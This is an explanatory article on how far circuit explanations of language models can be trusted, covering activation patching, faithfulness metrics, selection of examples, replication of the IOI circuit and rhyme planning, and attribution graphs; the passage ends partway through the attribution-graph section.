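# How reliable single circuit explanations of language models are

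## What a circuit explanation is and how it is tested

A circuit explanation describes how a language model produces one particular behaviour, such as correctly completing a certain kind of sentence. It attributes the behaviour to a small set of the model's internal parts and describes how they connect. Circuit explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A network's weights are readable, but they are millions of numbers produced by training, and nobody designed what they do. Researchers therefore infer the function of each part, largely by changing it and observing the effect on the output.

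A component is any part of the model that researchers can isolate and change. A circuit is a subset of the components and their connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually publish a circuit as a diagram of labelled boxes and arrows, and how much to trust the diagram depends on the experiments behind it. These experiments are easiest to follow through an example, and the most studied one is a circuit for a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

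### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, the model stores a vector (a list of 768 numbers) that at first encodes only the token and its position in the text. Twelve layers then add to this vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its result to it.

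Attention heads, twelve in each layer, move information between token positions. A head forms a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each position up to that point, and turns the matches into weights. It then brings over a "value" from each position in proportion to its weight. A head "attends" to a token when it puts most of its weight on that token. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, follows the heads in each layer. It transforms the information at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions.

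After its last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Each component adds its output to a shared stream, so a head in the tenth layer can directly read the output of a head in the third. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph in which each component has an edge to every later component that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph of that graph.

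### The running example: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They call the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. The plausible wrong answer is the subject, John. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

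Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons for preferring this measure to a plain probability. First, a component that makes any name more likely raises both logits and leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. Second, the measure suits a model whose components add their outputs together. Raising the "Mary" logit by two always raises the difference by two, but it can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

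A person could solve the task by finding the names, removing any name that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads form a circuit that does roughly this, and they sort those heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Where the heads work | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
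| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attending to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attending to "went" | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last position, attending to the second "John" | Turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last position, attending mostly to "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to, raising its logit |
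| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the last position | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | At the last position | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

Each label has its own evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues found that the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and that the more attention a head gave a name, the more its output favoured that name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed name tokens through the part of each head that determines its output. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. There is less evidence for the duplicate token labels, and Wang and colleagues list checks of these labels that they had no time to run.

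The circuit contains only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The circuit of 26 heads therefore shows how information about names travels through the model, but it depends on MLPs whose role it does not explain.

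### Activation patching

The basic experiment behind such a circuit is activation patching, which copies a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

1. Choose a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect.
2. Run the model on one of them and save the activations.
3. Run the model on the other, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the saved one.
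4. Let everything after that component compute as usual, and compare the output with that of the unpatched run.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can detect. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that respond to the landmark. If the corrupted prompt is instead an Italian translation of the clean one, patching finds components that respond to the language. Patching can't detect a component that behaves the same on both prompts, however much the model depends on it.

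A calculation with invented numbers shows how researchers score a patch. Take the IOI sentence as the clean prompt, and corrupt it by making Mary the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on both. Suppose the clean run gives 3.0 and the corrupted run gives −3.0, a gap of 6.0. Now copy one name mover head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and suppose the difference rises to −1.5. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

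(−1.5 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 1.5 / 6.0 = 25%.

If we then patch the same head in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, the difference might fall from 3.0 to 2.4. That is a drop of 0.6 out of 6.0, or 10%. The two directions test different things, so their results can differ without any error in the arithmetic.

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted run denoising, and the reverse noising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If two heads must both work before a third can give the answer, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough, denoising identifies both and noising one at a time identifies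 neither. Denoising a single late component can also restore the work of a whole chain of earlier ones, because its clean activation was computed from their clean outputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can appear to recover the right answer when it has only damaged the corrupted run. With the invented numbers, if the damage leaves the model favouring neither name, the logit difference goes from −3.0 to about zero. The formula counts this as 50% recovery, although nothing has restored the right answer. They advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

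### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with another value to remove what the component contributes. The need for a replacement makes this less simple than it sounds.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is an arbitrary value for the rest of the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head's output along some direction is 6 on the present prompt and averages 5 over similar prompts. Later components may depend on that 5 as a constant. Zero ablation removes the constant as well as the 1 that is specific to this prompt. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

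Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues used the IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", and averaged within each template. This keeps the grammar but removes the identity of the names and the repetition. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every IOI sentence repeats one.

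Resampling ablation, which is the same operation as noising, replaces the component's activation with its activation on one other prompt. This is appealing because the component only takes values that it produces on some input, which is not true of zero and may not be true of an average.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions involved in testing a circuit. These include which substitute value to use, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token position. A circuit's score varies with the test, yet no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

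### Direct and total effect

An attention head can raise the logit of "Mary" directly or by changing what a later head does. A component's total effect is the change in the logit difference when a researcher patches or ablates the component and recomputes everything after it. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through another attention head.

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. They run the original prompt and a second prompt with unrelated names, and save all the activations. Then they run the original prompt again with one head set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, so that no other head's output changes. They record the value that reaches a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or the input to a later head. In a last run, they set the receiver to that value and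 measure the logit difference. The MLPs are recomputed, not frozen, so an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct.

They found the circuit this way, working backwards from the output. With the final residual stream as receiver, the technique identified the name movers and the negative name movers. With the name movers' queries as receiver, it identified the four S-inhibition heads, which influence the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Ordinary patching would have shown that both groups matter, but not which acts on which. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda note that one component may affect the output only through a second, or it may affect the output itself while the second reads it and strengthens or weakens the signal. Only patching the paths one at a time distinguishes these two cases.

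The terms "total effect", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" have an older use that can cause confusion. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took them from causal inference, where they describe the effect of a change in the input. In their example, "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that", and the model's odds of "he" against "she" go from about 0.14 to 13.1. This change is the total effect of the edit. The indirect effect through a neuron is the change that results when the prompt still reads "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it would have had with "man". The direct effect is the change that results when the prompt reads "man" but the neuron keeps its value from "nurse". Circuit researchers therefore measure as a component's total effect what Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues call the indirect effect through it.

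### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored their candidate circuit against three criteria. Each criterion uses F, the average logit difference when they keep only certain heads and mean-ablate the rest. M stands for the full model and C for the circuit.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). This is meant to exclude circuits that cannot perform the task by themselves. The IOI circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. Later work often reports faithfulness as a ratio. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from both scores before dividing. A ratio of 0 then means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model.

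A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose that a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can give the answer. A circuit C that includes only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness adds the requirement that C and the full model M behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For any set of heads K in C, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). In the example, removing the included sub-circuit leaves C with nothing while M still works, and the difference in F shows that C is incomplete.

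The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps. They also ran a search that added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit fails this test, and they could not interpret the sets that produced large gaps, which mix heads from several groups.

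The full model passes both of these criteria trivially, so a third, minimality, tests whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that, once K is removed, removing that head as well has a noticeable effect. All 26 heads passed, but the effects counted as noticeable ranged from more than a third of the original logit difference for one duplicate token head to about 1% for two of the backup heads.

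A comparison in the same paper shows why faithfulness is not enough on its own. Wang and colleagues also measured the faithfulness of a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they proposed. But removing heads at random and by group showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

### Automated circuit discovery

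Researchers found the IOI circuit through a long series of manual patching experiments, a part of the search that algorithms can now do. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, takes the model's graph, prompts that show the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts, and a threshold. It works back from the output, replacing the activation on one edge at a time with its corrupted value and measuring how much further the predictions move from those of the full model. If the increase is below the threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. It returns the subgraph that remains. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges. ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution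 patching, from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimates the effects of all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the sensitivity of the score to that activation, then keeps the edges with the k largest estimates. These estimates are rough, and on one task they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects. Averaged over three tasks, the method still recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC did, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes to the ranking of edges mattering more than the exact sizes of the estimates. Neither algorithm labels the components it keeps, so a person still has to work out what each one does.

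### What a circuit paper may be claiming

The same circuit diagram can illustrate several claims, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend. The most modest claim is that the parts in the diagram matter, meaning that patching or ablating them changes the output on average over the test prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) writes this as an inequality between the model's output distributions with and without the intervention. This claim does not rule out that other parts matter too.

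Claiming that these parts suffice means claiming that the model can do this task without the particular contribution of everything outside the circuit. The 87% for the IOI circuit is such a claim, and it holds for sentences from the 15 templates, with mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names and the logit difference as the score.

To test a claim that certain parts of a model compute a particular variable, such as "the position of the first John", researchers write a simplified algorithm that contains the variable. They change the variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding swap inside the model, and check whether the two outputs change in the same way. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such tests as a different class from measurements of a component's effect, and Mueller and colleagues give them a separate track in their benchmark. Wang and colleagues,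 for example, found that the four S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. They constructed prompts that reversed one or both signals, then patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the model. The sum of 2.31 times the position signal and 0.99 times the name signal predicted the resulting logit difference well, with each signal counted as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. Mueller and colleagues later looked for the two variables in individual heads and found that the best match assigned position to three of the heads and the name to the fourth. Results like these specify what information the heads carry and how the answer depends on it, as well as showing that the heads matter.

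The most ambitious claim is that a circuit explains why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. For example, the model wrote "Mary" because certain heads detected the second "John" and steered the name movers away from him. This claim implies that the answer would have been different if those heads had written something else, and that the model actually used this route. Researchers often support such claims with attribution graphs, which they trace for one prompt at a time in a simplified stand-in for the model. An explanation of why a model succeeds should also help predict when it will fail, and Wang and colleagues tested this. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of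 the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They add that the trick is simple enough that someone could have found it without the circuit.

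## How the choice of examples makes explanations look stronger

Researchers working on a circuit explanation choose a behaviour to study, the prompts to test it on, the output token to explain and the part of the model to draw, then decide whether the result is worth publishing. These choices are reasonable, since nobody can study everything and readers learn more from clear cases. But they tend to favour cases that turned out well, so published examples can make a method look more reliable than it is.

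### Where selection enters

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku performs tasks such as doing arithmetic, suggesting diagnoses and writing rhymes. They traced attribution graphs in a simplified stand-in for the model, and they estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the examples in the paper as success cases and as "undoubtedly a biased sample". The estimate is rough and depends on what they judged satisfying, so it does not measure how many of the explanations are correct. Still, a success rate this low means that a reader should not expect the method to explain the next prompt.

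Researchers also filter the prompts, often keeping only those on which the model succeeds. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studied how GPT-2 small completes a war's end date, using only prompts for which the model gave a valid year. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced circuits only for couplets that the model had rhymed. Such filtering makes sense if the question is how the model gets the right answer, but it leaves the failures unexplained. It can also raise the scores, and Hanna and Ameisen point out that their filter inflated one of their accuracy figures.

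The choice of output token matters because an attribution graph explains one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues studied a response in which a specially trained model lists law schools and then abruptly advises the user to call 9-1-1. When they sampled 50 continuations, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote. They traced the first word of the 9-1-1 ending, "Remember", and found features that promote both endings. The graph therefore helps explain why the model changed the subject, but it does much less to explain why the model mentioned 9-1-1 rather than voting.

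A graph also contains far more than a diagram can show. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 1,182 features. A public version labelled by hand shows 21 of them in five groups, and those 21 carry 30% of the influence from the input to the output. Lindsey and colleagues note that many of the features they leave out are "boring", such as those that indicate only that a prompt involves numbers.

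Even so, the part of a circuit that people draw can have a large effect on the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo used prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, suppressing each state's features and amplifying the hand-labelled Dallas features. The model's answer changed to "Austin" for 38 of the 49 states. Random sets of features never had this effect.

The effect of publication is the hardest to measure because most unsuccessful analyses leave no record. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases they could not reach a satisfactory description, but readers cannot inspect those cases as closely as the successes.

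### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that a researcher tests each explanation with a loose check, and that a wrong explanation has a 10% chance of passing. If the researcher tries one prompt and the explanation passes, that is some evidence in its favour. Now suppose that the researcher tries 20 prompts and gets a wrong explanation every time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

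1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If the researcher publishes only an explanation that passed, readers see a tested result and have no way to know about the other attempts.

Reporting the number of attempts would let readers judge the result, because the same published example could appear whether one attempt in 20 passed or five did. Among 20 wrong explanations, two would pass on average, so one pass is no evidence that the method works. Five passes would be much better evidence, because 20 wrong explanations would produce five or more only about 4% of the time.

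A new test of the surviving explanation also helps. If a wrong explanation has a 10% chance of passing this test too, its chance of passing both is 1%. The chance that at least one of 20 wrong explanations passes both is then about 18%, down from 88% with one test. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies, fixed the labels and groups of features, and only then measured how changing those features affected the real model. Their two steps are less independent than the two tests in this calculation, because both rely on the same set of features.

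A single experiment can also include multiple attempts. Birardi and Paulo tried to switch the model's answer from one state capital to another for 2,450 pairs of states. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of feature groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. The success rate was 73%, which would be hard to interpret by itself, so they also tested random features, with three attempts per pair and the same search over strengths. These succeeded for only 0.7% of pairs, so extra attempts explain very little of the result.

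The researchers developed their method on state capitals and might have tuned it to those prompts without meaning to. When they applied it unchanged to other subjects, it succeeded for 78% of pairs of book characters, 42% of pairs of company products and 19% of pairs of paintings. Testing only state capitals would have overstated how well the method works on other subjects.

### What an average can hide

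A circuit can do well on average and still fail on many individual prompts. The faithfulness score for the IOI circuit, for example, compares only averages. A circuit whose logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would get a perfect score without matching the model on any prompt.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. Besides IOI and the task with war dates, called greater-than, they tested a circuit from a small model that predicts the next parameter in a description of a computer function. For each task they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is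 zero when the circuit and the model assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the worst IOI cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The dataset has only eight objects, so these are ordinary examples of the task. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but did not identify any. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

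This was a harder test than the original ones. In the earlier IOI dataset, the corrupted sentence differed from the original only in its names, but here it could also have a different place and object. Some of the divergence may therefore come from replacement activations that carry information about the wrong object. The absolute numbers are difficult to compare with earlier scores for this reason, but the change in dataset doesn't explain why the greater-than circuit had no comparable failures.

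uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many prompts such a test needs. If a researcher draws 59 prompts at random, the chance that at least one is among the worst 5% is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The worst score among the 59 is therefore very likely to be at least as bad as the score that 95% of all prompts stay within. Using the sample's 96th percentile as the bound instead of its worst score gives a tighter estimate, but it takes 1,282 prompts to reach the same confidence. In both cases the guarantee covers only prompts of the kind that the researcher sampled.

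Averaging can also distort the circuit itself, because many automatic methods sum an edge's scores across all token positions in a prompt. Suppose an edge scores 100 at one position and −95 at another, for a total of 5. An edge that scores 3 at each of ten positions totals 30 and ranks higher, even though it matters less at each position where it acts.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much cancellation across positions changes edge rankings for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once with positive and negative scores allowed to cancel across positions and once without. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between rankings made by a single method on different parts of the data, so chance variation does not account for the gap. When they scored each position separately on the greater-than task, they found circuits that were about as faithful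 with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

### Whether a circuit transfers to other prompts

Wang and colleagues had already shown that the model makes more mistakes when both names appear twice, as expected if the IOI circuit works by ruling out the repeated name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts, made by adding "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, and on a version in which Mary appears three times.

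The full model did worse on these prompts, with its average logit difference falling from 3.48 on the ordinary prompts to 2.12 with two Marys and 1.23 with three. The circuit's logit difference stayed high, at 3.12, 2.72 and 3.17. Its faithfulness, which is its logit difference divided by the full model's, therefore rose from 0.90 to 1.29 and then 2.59. A value above 1 is a failure here, because the circuit performs better than the model whose behaviour it should reproduce.

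Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the test, in which researchers ablate every path outside the circuit. The circuit's path for detecting repeated names covers only the second "John". In the full model, the second "Mary" also triggers this detection, and at least one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names. With the other paths ablated, the circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated, so it always steers away from John, which is the wrong answer.

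They then searched for new circuits on the harder prompts. The new circuits used all the heads of the original circuit and shared 92% of its edges on prompts with two Marys and 85% on prompts with three. So the heads remain important outside the original templates, but the simple description of what they do and the original faithfulness score don't apply there.

Several studies trace a separate circuit for each prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that IOI circuits form distinct families, with no single circuit for the whole task. How closely the families follow the sentence templates depends on the model, and in Gemma finer details of the prompt seem to matter more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that groups examples without being given their task or type. In GPT-2, it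 separated IOI prompts with two people from those with three. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds little overlap between the circuits for different templates. It criticises the common practice of averaging over many templates, which assumes that they all share one circuit. If they don't, the averaged circuit may not describe how the model handles any of them.

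Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing, though. To check, researchers can run each circuit on the prompts that produced the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this test to a task in which a model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. It extracts 75 circuits from five models, using groups of prompts made from common or rare tokens. The circuits for different groups contained different edges, but edges found with only one group also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

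The copying study also checked that its test could detect a real difference. It trained small models on a task with two rules, confirmed that different components handled the two rules, and found that the test could distinguish them. But the study varied only how common the tokens were, while the studies that found separate IOI circuits varied the sentences. The copying result therefore does not show that the IOI circuits are interchangeable too.

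One way to show this variation is to report how often each component appears. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a method that extracts a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that occur in at least a chosen share of those circuits. An explanation should distinguish a component that occurs in 95% of the circuits from one that occurs in 30%, even if their average effects are similar.

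### Does rhyme planning appear in other models?

One of Lindsey and colleagues' most striking examples is a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a different line that ended in "habit". They concluded that the model chooses possible rhymes in advance and writes towards them.

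"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. Either the tools missed the features in the other half, or the model does not always plan. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This result shows that the model can use such a feature once it is inserted, but not how often the model plans on its own.

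Later studies separate two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word. The "rabbit" example appears to involve both.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe the original evidence as "a small number of persuasive examples" from a model that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, then added that difference to the model's internal state at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming.

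To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line led up to it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal. Only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, responded strongly to changes at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Claude.

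*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 14 open models. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline. The probes found a clear signal in the largest model of each of the three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline state with the state from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models, although the same change at the rhyme word usually worked in all but the smallest. A model can therefore hold information about a rhyme at the newline without using it there. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of prompts, and success rates for individual pairs in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90%.

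Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the original Anthropic paper) studied five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found planning in a simpler task. When the largest model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it produce "an" rather than "a".

Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the second lines written under this intervention led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. The circuits suggest that, unlike Claude, these models write most of the line with little planning and, near the end, retrieve the sound from the first line.

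The two groups therefore disagree about backward planning, even though both tested Qwen-3 models. Their methods may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features misses a fair number of them, so their intervention may have left part of a plan in place. Maar and colleagues changed the model's whole state along one direction and did not need to identify individual features.

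These studies support a narrower version of the original finding. Open models carry rhyme information forward, and at least one handles it at the newline much as Claude seems to. But most of the open models tested do not rely on the newline, and the evidence that they write towards a chosen word is mixed.

### Replication by AI agents

Repeating old analyses takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to use AI agents for it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write its own test prompts. They gave it the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. A second model, GPT-5, compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a version that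 received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

Some of the disagreements pointed to problems in the published work. One study had called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The researchers then checked the head on 150 samples of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The head may still play that role in the IOI sentences for which the label was proposed, but the label is misleading as a general description. Several heads in a circuit for tracking objects in boxes also did not consistently behave as the paper had described.

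Agreement was also hard to interpret, because an agent could reproduce the right answer from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed many of the heads and their published roles. During the analysis, however, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from those in the original paper.

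Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results. Its performance fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain its success. Smaller amounts made little difference, perhaps because the agent relied on memory or could still see the pattern through the noise.

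They also devised a test that does not depend on published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the groups of heads in five published circuits were all more coherent than random groups. They scored from 0.02 to 0.21 out of a maximum of 1, while random groups scored below zero. The published groupings therefore reflect real structure in the models, but the groups are less distinct than they look in a diagram of labelled boxes.

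### What a hand-picked example can establish

Lindsey and colleagues defend their examples as "existence proofs". If the experiments are sound, finding one model that plans a rhyme on one prompt is enough to show that a language model can do so, even if the example isn't typical. Examples can also give other researchers specific predictions to test, as the "rabbit" couplet did for three groups that later examined how open models prepare a rhyme. Two of those groups used methods different from the original team's.

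Results from a method that did not use IOI as a target also support the IOI circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) searched for components specific to particular tasks and found seven units specific to IOI, six of which are in heads from the published circuit. Seven heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would be expected to include only one or two of the circuit's 26. Restoring these seven units improved performance on IOI and had no clear effect on any other task.

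Critics have complained about selected examples for years. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper raised this criticism of 2020 research on circuits in image classifiers. That work came before most of the tests described here, so his criticism is now mainly of historical interest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader criticism with Laura Hiscott in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that the field's celebrated results have repeatedly failed to last.

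That charge is too strong for IOI and rhyme planning. Researchers keep finding the IOI heads in new analyses, and rhyme planning has appeared in other models. But the simplest version of each explanation, that one short algorithm explains every IOI sentence and that models in general plan their rhymes at the newline, did not hold up. These two results are among the most closely studied in the field, so they are little evidence of how many less prominent circuits would survive the same scrutiny.

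## Circuits traced in a simplified stand-in for the model

The IOI circuit came from experiments on GPT-2 small itself, while the rhyme-planning example came from an attribution graph of a simplified stand-in, called a replacement model. The stand-in is much easier to interpret, but a circuit traced in it explains the real model only if both reach the answer by the same steps, a property researchers call mechanistic faithfulness.

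### How an attribution graph is made

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in an explanation. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a separate network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder usually has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but a penalty during training means that only a few are active on any one token. These units are called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a sum that ends in 5.

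In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, and keep the attention heads.
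2. At each layer and token, measure the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. Add this difference back as a constant, called an error term.
3. Freeze the attention patterns at the values they take on this prompt. Do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream before each component reads it.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
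5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Freezing makes the fourth step simple, because the input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features. The weight adds up all the direct routes from one to the other, including those through frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "6 + 9" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "sum ends in 5" feature. The edge is then 2.0. If the other edges into the target add up to 0.7, its total input is 2.7, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

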